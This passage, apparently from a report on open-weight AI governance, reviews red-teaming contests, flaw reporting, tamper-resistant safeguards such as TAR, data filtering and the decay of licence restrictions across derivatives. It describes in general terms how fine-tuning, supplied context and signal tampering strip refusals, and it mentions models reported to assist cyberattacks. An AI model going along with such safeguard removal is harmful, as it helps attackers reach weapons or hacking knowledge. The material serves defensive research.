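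It isn't clear whether any later model changed because of the contest. OpenAI listed its responses to many of the reviewers' recommendations, but tracing the effects of the winning entries would require a similar list for them. The contest began after gpt-oss was released, so its findings could help with future models and with products built on gpt-oss, but could not delay the release.

OpenAI handled GPT-5, a closed model, differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that, on its own, got the model to answer all ten of the program's biology questions. OpenAI chose the participants and bound them to secrecy. It could fix GPT-5 before others learned of a flaw, whereas publicity about gpt-oss was useful because other developers and users had to protect themselves.

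### Reports that nobody requested

Contestants knew where to send their findings and that judges would read them, but researchers who find a flaw on their own have no such assurance. Moonshot, for example, had not answered Mindgard's report of a way to bypass Kimi 2.6's refusals, and it did not reply to CBS News.

Peter Garraghan of Mindgard considers the initial trick common. He was more worried that the model then kept producing dangerous material without further prompting and created an assistant with even fewer restrictions. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them, but that is no reason for a developer to ignore the report. Moonshot could at least have warned users and tested its next model for the same problem.

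*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises proposals from a paper with 34 authors. Researchers would use a standard form that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and, where relevant, gives the frequency of the bad output. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and would pay for reports of safety problems as well as security holes. Many companies currently offer only an email address for reporting flaws.

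They also propose a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected, including other developers, hosting platforms and companies with products built on the model. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because a flaw often appears in several systems and the original developer may not know who has made derivatives. The centre would still need to know which models are related, which many model pages do not record.

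Longpre and Appel would delay publication of sensitive flaws while companies prepare fixes. That works well for a hosted model, but some people will keep the flawed version of an open-weight model however long the centre waits. For such models, the centre would have to weigh the value of warning users against the help that publication gives attackers.

### Letting others write the rules

In October 2025, OpenAI released two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that check text against a set of rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers write the rules themselves and give them to the model along with the text. A forum for teenagers and a medical service could therefore use the same model with different rules and change them without retraining it.

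Developers can also modify the weights, which OpenAI published under the same licence as gpt-oss. Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee welcomed this in Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), but called it only a beginning. They pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed the policies behind its own safety systems. Outsiders could write new rules but could not examine or change the ones OpenAI applied to its own products.

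OpenAI has published ready-made policies that developers can edit, including its *Teen Safety Policy Pack*. It also worked with ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools. ROOST (2025) started a group for people using such models, where members share test results with the models' makers. This gives feedback a clear recipient. But the tool protects only services whose operators choose to use it, and someone running an uncensored model at home can leave it out.

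### Whether other developers followed

Few developers seem to have adopted tests like OpenAI's. As of April 2026, most of the model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of their proposed standards. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage these risks. A company that publishes a worst-case test gives critics evidence against its model that they don't have against competitors that publish nothing.

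Governments have begun to test some models before their weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, reported that the safeguards had failed to stop the model from helping with attacks, and that Moonshot published the weights anyway. Stronger refusals would have helped only until someone removed them, so the model's capabilities without any refusals mattered more for the release.

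## Outside tests of safeguards and the move to filtered training data

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can quickly undo ordinary refusal training, so researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. In 2024 one team published a way to make models resist tampering, but other researchers soon showed that it was weaker than it had appeared. In 2025 EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute instead trained models from scratch on data with dangerous text filtered out.

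### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) described a method called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and applied it to an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to suppress expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks.

TAR first trains the model to turn its internal representations of text on the unwanted subject into random noise. Fine-tuning easily reverses this, so TAR then trains the model to resist fine-tuning. It repeatedly simulates an attack by training the model on unwanted text, with each simulated attack lasting up to 64 steps. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.) TAR then changes the starting weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

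Tamirisa and colleagues measured the results with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge close to weapons work but not itself dangerous. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The researchers attacked the biology version of the model in 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning.

| Version of Llama 3 | Biology score before attacks | Average biology score after attacks | Score on other subjects before attacks |
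|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| With LLMU, an earlier method | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| With TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Both methods hid the knowledge at first, but only TAR kept most of it hidden after the attacks. TAR also made the model noticeably worse at other subjects. Its training minimises λ × (the attacker's success) + (the damage to other abilities), so a larger λ gives more protection but does more damage. The table shows the results for λ = 4. When Tamirisa and colleagues set λ to 1, the score on other subjects rose to 62.5 per cent, but the biology score after attacks also rose, to 39.9 per cent.

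TAR did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to get around the model's refusals succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary model.

### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and Google, tested TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise, using the models and code that each defence's creators had published. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* first appeared in December 2024. At that point, TAR's creators claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and they had tested it against 28 attacks.

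Qi and colleagues reran three of those attacks five times each, with the attacker's training text in a different order each time. TAR's creators had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was above 60 per cent, close to the score of the unprotected model, and an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate reports of runs in which the defence did unusually well.

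Other small choices also affected the results. Attacks worked more reliably with a widely used training program than with the original team's code. When Qi and colleagues asked the first published TAR model the questions in Llama's normal chat format, it scored above 45 per cent before any tampering.

The original TAR paper had also averaged its results over all 28 attacks, although 20 of them were variations on one approach. A developer learns little about security from an average if one attack in the set works well. The paper did report that an attack using LoRA largely broke the safeguard, but it did not emphasise this in its claims.

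The most serious finding was that the safeguards had not removed the knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless text that its creators had wanted it to retain, and its score on the weapons-related questions largely recovered, even though that text could not have taught it the answers. The RepNoise model also largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples.

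Qi and colleagues recommended that developers say exactly which attacks such defences are meant to withstand, rather than concluding that the defences were useless. Makers of safes already do this. One standard rating means that an expert with common burglary tools needs more than 15 minutes to open the safe.

### A corrected model and a smaller claim

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues describe two faults they found. The text they had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the material they were trying to suppress. After they cleaned the text and retrained the model, the weakness in chat format disappeared. The second fault, in Hugging Face's data-loading software, had made the test attacks present text in orders already used during training.

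With that fault corrected, TAR still held up consistently for 500 steps but not for 1,000, as Qi and colleagues had found. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". It reports averages over three runs of each attack and thanks five of the people who had tested the method.

Outside testing worked well here because Tamirisa and colleagues had published their weights and code, which let other researchers find specific faults, and because the people who received the findings acted on them. Qi and colleagues then tested the new model and found that it had become too sensitive to harmless biology questions. The narrower claim is also of limited use, because an attacker who can run 500 steps of fine-tuning can usually run 1,000.

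### Leaving the dangerous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their comparison, partly because Qi and colleagues had found that TAR was weak against fine-tuning and damaged models' other abilities. They suspected that methods applied after a model's main training could not change its knowledge deeply enough, so they filtered the training data to keep the model from acquiring unwanted knowledge.

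They built the filter in two parts:

- A language model read 24,453 biology documents associated with the WMDP questions and drew up a list of telling terms, such as "pathogen". A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of them and passed immediately.
- A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then judge the rest. It let through those that seemed harmless, such as ordinary biology articles, and rejected those close to the unwanted subject.

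The whole filtering process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, because the word search, which takes little computation, handled most of the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues used a strong and a weaker version of the filter. The strong version deleted every document that the word search had flagged, without using the classifier, and this removed 8.4 per cent of the main training set. The weaker version filtered the main training set in the same way, but used the classifier on a smaller set of high-quality text for the final phase of training. This cut deletions there from 9.4 to 5 per cent.

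They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. For comparison, they trained an identical model on unfiltered data. After the main training, they also gave copies of that model a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the WMDP questions, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. Before using the questions, O'Brien and colleagues removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder test, in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives.

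On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering at hiding knowledge on the multiple-choice questions. Neither method visibly reduced ability outside biology on tests of 53 school and university subjects, common sense and reading.

### How hard the filtered models were to retrain

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the kind of test that TAR had failed, did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

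Ten thousand steps is still not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That figure may overstate the obstacle, because an attacker doesn't need to write the tests and the datasets include published papers. But text that is actually dangerous may be much harder to assemble.

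Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the matching summaries. Circuit breaking made it harder to get answers this way, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

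O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it. That is true for these questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary. The test therefore doesn't show how much a filtered model could help someone who couldn't follow a difficult technical document.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that errors would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the real questions, possibly because the false documents still made the models familiar with the vocabulary, which helped them guess.

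### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

A model trained to refuse questions about beekeeping still has the knowledge to answer them. Refusal training changes when the model uses that knowledge, and a few examples of helpful answers can reverse that change. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model retains.

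If the training data never mentioned bees, the same few examples would make the model willing to answer, but it still wouldn't know how to recognise a diseased hive. Someone would have to obtain a beekeeping library and train the model on it.

This argument applies to facts that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. It works less well for general behaviour, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, because a model needs no special facts to be rude. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes another way to shape behaviour, which includes rewriting harmful text, for example as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is sensitive. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

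Filtering out toxic text can even make a model easier to trick, perhaps because it needs some exposure to harmful requests to recognise them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that filtering can remove a model's knowledge but not its tendencies. This is still a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

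### Coding, cost and larger models

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues published their full list of 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The problems concern choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them after tampering, releasing them in stages and tracing their spread. The 22 authors include people who had worked on TAR, RepNoise, the Princeton tests and *Deep Ignorance*. The group accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult.

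Computer hacking may be the hardest subject to filter, because repairing a security hole takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Even if a developer deleted hacking guides, a model that is good at reading code might still find a program's weaknesses. Deleting enough programming text to prevent this would ruin the model for one of its main uses. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between repair and attack knowledge as an open question, and also ask whether models could piece together dangerous abilities from documents that each look harmless.

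Running a filter takes little compute, but correcting its mistakes can take a lot. The word search in *Deep Ignorance* deleted many harmless documents, and a filter for a commercial model would also have to work in many languages. A developer may discover a fault only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start the training again.

Nobody knows how well the method works on much larger models. A filter that catches 99 per cent of a million dangerous documents still lets 10,000 through, and a larger model may learn more from each of them. Casper and colleagues think the weak effect of OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss suggests that the details of a filter matter. In an August 2026 version of their paper, they give priority to research on how realistic changes to training data affect the most advanced models.

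### Later experiments

Results from late 2026 are mixed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and periodically interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical research as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. The balance between protection and damage to other abilities improved as the models grew, but a one-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

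*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Biologists study and design proteins with these models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. The researchers could reverse the effects of filtering at relatively low cost. Related proteins share many patterns, so a model may learn much of what it needs from the sequences that remain. This doesn't overturn the findings on models trained on ordinary text, but it is a reason not to assume that filtering will protect every kind of biological model.

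The protein researchers withheld their models, their fine-tuning code and the data they had filtered out, because they feared that publication would help attackers. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out but published their models and code. Outsiders can therefore attack the *Deep Ignorance* models directly, but to check the protein result they have to rebuild the experiment from its description.

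*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that researchers have focused too much on fine-tuning. Someone running a model on their own computer can also change its prompts or interfere with its internal signals while it runs, often with far fewer resources. O'Brien and colleagues had seen a hint of this when attacks on internal signals were surprisingly effective on their multiple-choice test.

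### What developers say they filter

Research on filtering is much easier to find than evidence of whether developers use it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were among the companies that had mentioned removing harmful content from training data. None said precisely what it had removed, how much it had removed, what method it had used or how it had checked the result. The companies made these statements while the *Deep Ignorance* research was still under way, so the statements are not evidence that the paper persuaded anyone.

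The word "filtering" can also refer to different things. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI described Beam, its first open-weight model, which has about 501 billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company filtered sexual content and personal data out of the main training set, and it leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. This filtering protects privacy and removes some unpleasant material, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning dangerous biology. Reflection also trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, and reports that the published version declines or redirects 88.9 per cent of them.

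Z.AI has endorsed filtering more directly. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, while acknowledging its limits. But they do not say that Z.AI filtered the data for its own models.

Checking whether a filter worked requires testing the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in August 2025. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for such tests, found no evidence in public documents that leading developers of open-weight models were running them rigorously.

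## Use restrictions: what survives in derivatives

Besides changing the model itself through filtering and refusal training, many developers publish its weights under a licence or policy that forbids uses such as fraud or surveillance. They usually want these rules to cover derivatives too. A fine-tuned or merged model keeps most of the original's abilities, but its weights don't contain the terms, so its maker has to restate them. An audit of more than two million models on Hugging Face found that most descendants of restricted models no longer showed a restriction by the second generation.

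### Licences with conditions on behaviour

Traditional open-source licences don't limit what people use the software for. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) proposed licences that do, for developers who wanted to share a model widely but keep it out of uses such as mass surveillance. These developers could instead hold parts of the model back, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, or charge enough to keep most people away. A licence seemed less drastic, and unlike a company's ethical guidelines, the developer could enforce it in court. Contractor and colleagues, several of whom belonged to a group that promotes these licences, warned that developers who used them would have to detect violations and be prepared to sue.

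The BigScience collaboration released BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that allowed people to publish modified versions under different terms, but banned a list of uses for both the model and its derivatives. It also asked the public to comment on the licence. In yjernite's discussion thread, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one user objected to a clause about generated content such as posts, articles and tweets.

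BigScience later turned BLOOM's licence into OpenRAIL-M, a licence for any kind of model. BigScience explained that "open" means anyone can use and share the model without paying royalties, as long as the restrictions always apply. Whoever passes the model on must include them "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that covers it. A version for image generators, archived as ScanCode LicenseDB's *bigscience open rail m2*, lets derivatives have other terms if they keep at least the same restrictions. The licence from BigCode, a related project that builds models for programming, is also in ScanCode LicenseDB and gives makers of derivatives more freedom by accepting a similar list of restrictions that serves the same purpose.

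Suppose Ana fine-tunes an OpenRAIL-M model and Ben downloads her version. Ana has to put the restrictions in her own licence, and if she forgets, Ben may never see them. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the licence's wording, points out that Ana only has to make the restrictions enforceable, not enforce them, and that the clause doesn't make clear who can. Ana has little reason to pursue Ben, and BigScience probably doesn't know he exists.

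Meta made its acceptable use policy part of the licence for Llama 2. The licence also protected Meta's own interests by barring users from training other models on Llama's output and requiring them to cover Meta's losses if a third party brought a claim over their use of the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face had Llama 2's licence by early 2024.

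### What the policies forbid

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, 21 banned content that harms children, and only 7 mentioned weapons. These counts depend on the policies' exact wording. All 30 policies banned illegal content, so one that doesn't mention weapons may still forbid using the model to make them.

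The 12 developers that published weights had longer lists than the others (an average of 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20), even though they have much less power to enforce them. Klyman suggests that open developers often copy a standard list. He also thinks a long list may be less of a burden for them, since they can't police individual users anyway.

Differences in use restrictions matter when people combine models. Meta's policy had 44 restrictions, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, had 6. Someone who merges models from both has to work out which of Meta's rules should apply to the result, and may find it easier to leave the licence field blank.

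Developers also put their lists of restricted uses in different places. Meta and BigScience include them in the licence. Cohere attaches an addendum to a standard non-commercial licence. Google has a separate policy for its Gemma models and refers to it in their model cards. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website but does not mention it in the models' cards or licences.

### Why Apache 2.0 conflicts with a list of forbidden uses

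Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which OpenAI also chose for gpt-oss. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives everyone a broad copyright licence to copy, modify and redistribute the work. Section 4 sets conditions for passing the work on, such as including a copy of the licence and keeping the copyright notices, but doesn't allow the developer to add a list of forbidden uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that any such list is in tension with the licence, which will often override it.

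For example, a developer might publish a model under Apache 2.0 and post a policy on its website that forbids military use. If a drone manufacturer downloads the model, the licence already permits this use. To enforce the policy, the developer would have to show that the company had also agreed to it. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew about them or should have known. Either is hard to show if the model's page doesn't mention the policy.

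Use restrictions conflict with the definition of open source, so slightly redrafting the licence cannot remove the conflict. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that discriminate against a field of activity. Chae and colleagues propose a modified Apache licence with a list of forbidden uses attached. It would be clearer than two documents that contradict each other, but a model published under it would not be open source.

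Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid restrictions. Klyman points out that a customer's lawyers may recommend a model without restrictions. A developer that wants as many companies as possible to build on its model will find Apache 2.0 attractive, even if it would prefer that some companies not use the model.

### What 500 popular models disclose

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

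| What the model had | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific information | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The count of policies leaves out Alibaba's because Qwen's model cards and licences don't refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, so counting them as covered would have raised the share with a policy to about 40 per cent. Chae and colleagues had good reason to leave the policy out, since someone reading a Qwen page would not learn that it existed. But the low figure is partly due to a missing link that Alibaba could easily add.

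More popular models were no better documented than others in the sample. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a model's documentation used. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many such terms and Qwen few. Counting terms is a crude way to judge documentation, because a vague warning about "harmful content" scores as well as a test result. Even so, a larger readership evidently doesn't lead developers to write more. All 500 models were popular by Hugging Face's standards, so the result is weak evidence about the obscure derivatives that make up most of the site.

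### Tracing a million derivations

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how long use restrictions stay visible as people build models from other models. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one it was built from.

Many model pages name the parent model in a standard field or tag, which Xu and colleagues accepted as given. For other pages, their software searched the descriptions for phrases such as "fine-tuned from" and the model names for suffixes that usually indicate a compressed version. It ignored tables that only compared test scores and kept only the references it could match to a model on the site.

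To check the links, the team had GPT-5 read 417 model pages and identify the parents. The software found 93.8 per cent of the parents that GPT-5 found, and 94.2 per cent of its links matched GPT-5's. It did worse on models for which GPT-5 found no parent, leaving only 68.9 per cent of them without one. Some of the lineages in the audit are therefore probably wrong. GPT-5 could also be mistaken, though a newer model that read 60 of the pages identified exactly the same parents for 53.

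A second program looked for restrictions in the licence file on a model's page or, if the page only named a well-known licence, in the standard text of that licence. It searched for prohibitions near words for harmful uses, such as "malware" or "surveillance", and for references to acceptable use policies and known restrictive licences. Xu and colleagues tested it on 200 licence texts that a person and GPT-5 had classified separately, with disagreements resolved afterwards. The program found 81 of the 89 restrictive licences and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 111.

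They then took the 1,916 models that had restrictions and no known parent, and traced their descendants for up to ten generations, finding 133,812.

### The half-life of a restriction

Xu and colleagues counted a restriction as surviving if the descendant's own licence information still showed one. The surviving share roughly halved every 1.31 generations, so the share left after *d* generations is 0.5^(*d*/1.31), or about 59 per cent after one generation, 20 per cent after three and 2.5 per cent after seven.

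These percentages come from a curve fitted to the data. The curve fits closely, but the real share in any one generation can be somewhat higher or lower. Restrictions declined at different speeds in different model families, but the decline was sharp in all the main ones, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Merging restricted models with unrestricted ones may make the loss of use restrictions slightly more likely. Makers declared a permissive licence for 6.6 per cent of merged models with both kinds of parent, compared with 4.5 per cent of those whose parents with known terms were all restricted. The gap remained after Xu and colleagues adjusted for several differences between the groups, but they could not balance the ages of the models, so older licensing habits might explain some of it.

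### The seven-generation boundary

Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public record was complete enough to show which restrictions applied to a model. They counted a record as incomplete if the licence of the model or any of its ancestors was missing or unclear, and they did the same for some merged models whose parents had conflicting terms. By the seventh generation, more than 80 per cent of descendants had incomplete records. The researchers call this boundary the "governance horizon".

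A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Leaving merged models aside, there are four common cases:

| Descendant of a restricted model | Restriction still visible? | Record complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the restriction, and every ancestor has a clear licence | Yes | Yes |
| Has an MIT licence, and every ancestor has a clear licence | No | Yes |
| Repeats the restriction, but an ancestor has no licence information | Yes | No |
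| Has no licence information of its own | No | No |

The MIT-licensed model counts as a lost restriction in the half-life calculation. But its record is complete, because an investigator can see both the original ban and the later licence that omits it. If the ban came from an OpenRAIL licence, the investigator can also see that the two licences conflict.

| Generation | Restriction still visible (fitted curve) | Record complete (observed) |
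|---|---|---|
| First | 59% | 38% |
| Sixth | 4% | 26% |
| Seventh | 2.5% | 9% |

The columns also count models differently. A descendant of several restricted models can count more than once toward the half-life but counts only once in the figures for complete records, so subtracting one column from the other would be meaningless.

The figure of seven generations depends partly on the threshold Xu and colleagues chose. They would have put the boundary at six generations if the threshold had been 70 per cent of records incomplete, and at one if it had been 60 per cent. The share of complete records also didn't fall steadily. It was 38 per cent in the first generation, sometimes rose above half in the next three, and then dropped again.

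The first generation probably matters more in practice than later ones. Sixty-two per cent of the direct descendants of restricted models already had incomplete records, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 7 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to models that had gone through two or more rounds of modification.

But a reader can sometimes work out the terms of a model whose record is "incomplete". Xu and colleagues classified a model's licence as unknown unless it was a recognised permissive licence or contained ethical restrictions. An ordinary non-commercial licence would therefore count as unknown even though its terms are plain. So would an empty licence field on a model whose page links directly to Llama. A reader could follow that link to Llama's terms, but couldn't be sure whether the model's maker had added others. The audit therefore probably overstates how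 many records are useless to a patient reader, but it shows fairly well how many are useless to software that checks models automatically.

### Comparison with ordinary software

Xu and colleagues tested whether restrictions fade in the same way on PyPI, the main public library of Python software packages. They started from packages with strict "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute a modified version to share it under the same terms. They scored the licences of packages that depended on these from 1 for strict copyleft to 0 for fully permissive.

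The average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference from Hugging Face to how the two systems record ancestry. A Python package normally lists the packages it needs in a file that installation software reads. If the list is wrong, the package may not work, so its author has a reason to keep it accurate. A fine-tuned model runs even if its page doesn't name its parent.

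That explanation is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The PyPI scores measure how strict a licence is, while the Hugging Face boundary concerns whether the record is complete. Copyleft rules are also quite different from a ban on surveillance. At the sixth step, the PyPI average jumped to 0.78. Xu and colleagues give this little weight because it rests on only 80 packages, but it is well above the earlier figures even allowing for their margin of error. A restriction can't grow stronger through inheritance alone, so the kinds of package found at each depth must also affect the averages.

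The early losses are also fairly similar. Packages one step from their sources had already lost nearly half of the sources' strictness, so clear records of ancestry didn't prevent a large initial drop. Those records may have helped prevent the continuing decline that Xu and colleagues saw among models.

### What a platform could do

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that Hugging Face could apply to models with missing or unclear licences. Under the first, a model would inherit the strictest terms of any ancestor. Under the second, it would inherit terms only if its ancestors' terms agreed. Under the third, every model would have to declare its terms, with restrictions as the default if it had no ancestor. They then varied the share of these models that the platform reached.

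| Share of affected models reached | Average boundary if models inherit the strictest terms | Average boundary if every model must declare terms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 generations | 7.3 generations |
| 50% | 7 generations | 8.5 generations |
| 75% | 8.5 generations | 19.8 generations |
| 100% | More than 30 generations | More than 30 generations |

The rule that required ancestors to agree gave almost the same results as the rule that took the strictest terms. Both did little until the platform reached nearly every affected model, because many of these models have no ancestor with clear terms. The declaration rule helped sooner because it fills in terms for those models too. But its average at 75 per cent is uncertain, because the boundary fell anywhere from 8 generations to more than 30, depending on which models the simulation happened to reach.

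The simulation counts a record as complete once a model has any terms, even if they are wrong. If a hobbyist publishes an original model without a licence, the default would label it restricted, even though she may have wanted no restrictions. A required field can also encourage people to choose whichever answer lets them finish the upload. Hugging Face could reduce this problem by filling in the parent's terms and asking the uploader to confirm them.

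Xu and colleagues would eventually like the terms to stay with the model. They suggest signed records of a model's ancestry, licence information inside the weight files, or a platform-run register of derivatives. They acknowledge that this technology is at an early stage. Someone hiding a model's origin might also be able to strip information from its file, so these measures would mainly help people willing to follow the rules.

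The audit covers one platform at one moment, so it can't show whether things are getting better or worse. It also excluded models with restricted access, so it may have missed some of the developers who are most careful about who uses their work.

### From models to applications

Restrictions also disappear when programmers put a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They then searched GitHub for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models, checking that the code loaded the model and didn't only mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories.

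About 19 per cent of the models with a licence had one written specially for machine learning, often with restrictions on use. When an application used such a model, its own licence was of the same kind only 0.4 per cent of the time and was nearly always permissive otherwise. Jewitt and colleagues judged that 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5 per cent) violated the model's licence. In 85 per cent of these cases, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one.

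The violation rate depends heavily on the rules used to judge it. It was 3.2 per cent under the compatibility rules from a European Commission tool and 1.1 per cent under those from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues consider their own rules more accurate because the others weren't designed for AI licences. They found that these licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, whatever licence the application's own code has.

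Their approach may count too many violations, though. A short program that downloads Llama when run contains none of Llama's weights, so its author can normally choose any licence for her own code. That choice doesn't release anyone from Llama's terms. She may have broken Llama's licence if it required her to repeat those terms and she didn't, but whether it did depends on its exact wording and on whether she distributed the model at all. The 0.4 per cent figure shows that the terms are rarely visible in the application, but it is much weaker evidence that the programmers broke the law.

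Programmers could easily fix many of the licence conflicts between models and applications. Software that Jewitt and colleagues built to check licences could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4 per cent of cases. The rest are harder to fix. For example, a company that has built a product on a model whose licence forbids commercial use may need to replace the model.

Programmers also drop the terms of permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, including the duty to pass on the licence text and copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, found that 95.8 per cent of the models labelled with such licences did not include the full text. Even when a model had both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent of the applications that used it kept the notice. Because these conditions take almost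 no effort to meet and prohibit no uses, the widespread failure to meet them suggests that carelessness also explains much of the loss of stricter terms.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones as people modify models. Model cards also get shorter and more often contain automatically generated text. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* shows the share of downloads rising for licences with acceptable use policies and falling for unrestricted ones. Both findings can be true, because large developers may be adding restrictions to the models that people download most, while those who modify the models leave the restrictions out.

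### Missing terms and actual misuse

None of these audits measured how people used the models. People may use a derivative with no licence information for something as harmless as summarising recipes, and they can run scams with a model whose page displays every restriction in full. The half-life of 1.31 generations therefore describes how quickly the written rules disappear, not whether harmful use is rising or falling.

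When a derivative's licence leaves out the original use restrictions, the omission matters most for people who would have followed them. A hospital's lawyers might reject a model that forbids medical advice, but only if they can see the rule. A criminal who downloads an uncensored model probably won't change his plans because of a paragraph in the licence.

Platforms also lose a reason to act, such as the voice-software licence that Hugging Face cited when it removed the Xi Jinping model.

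### Whether anyone could enforce the terms

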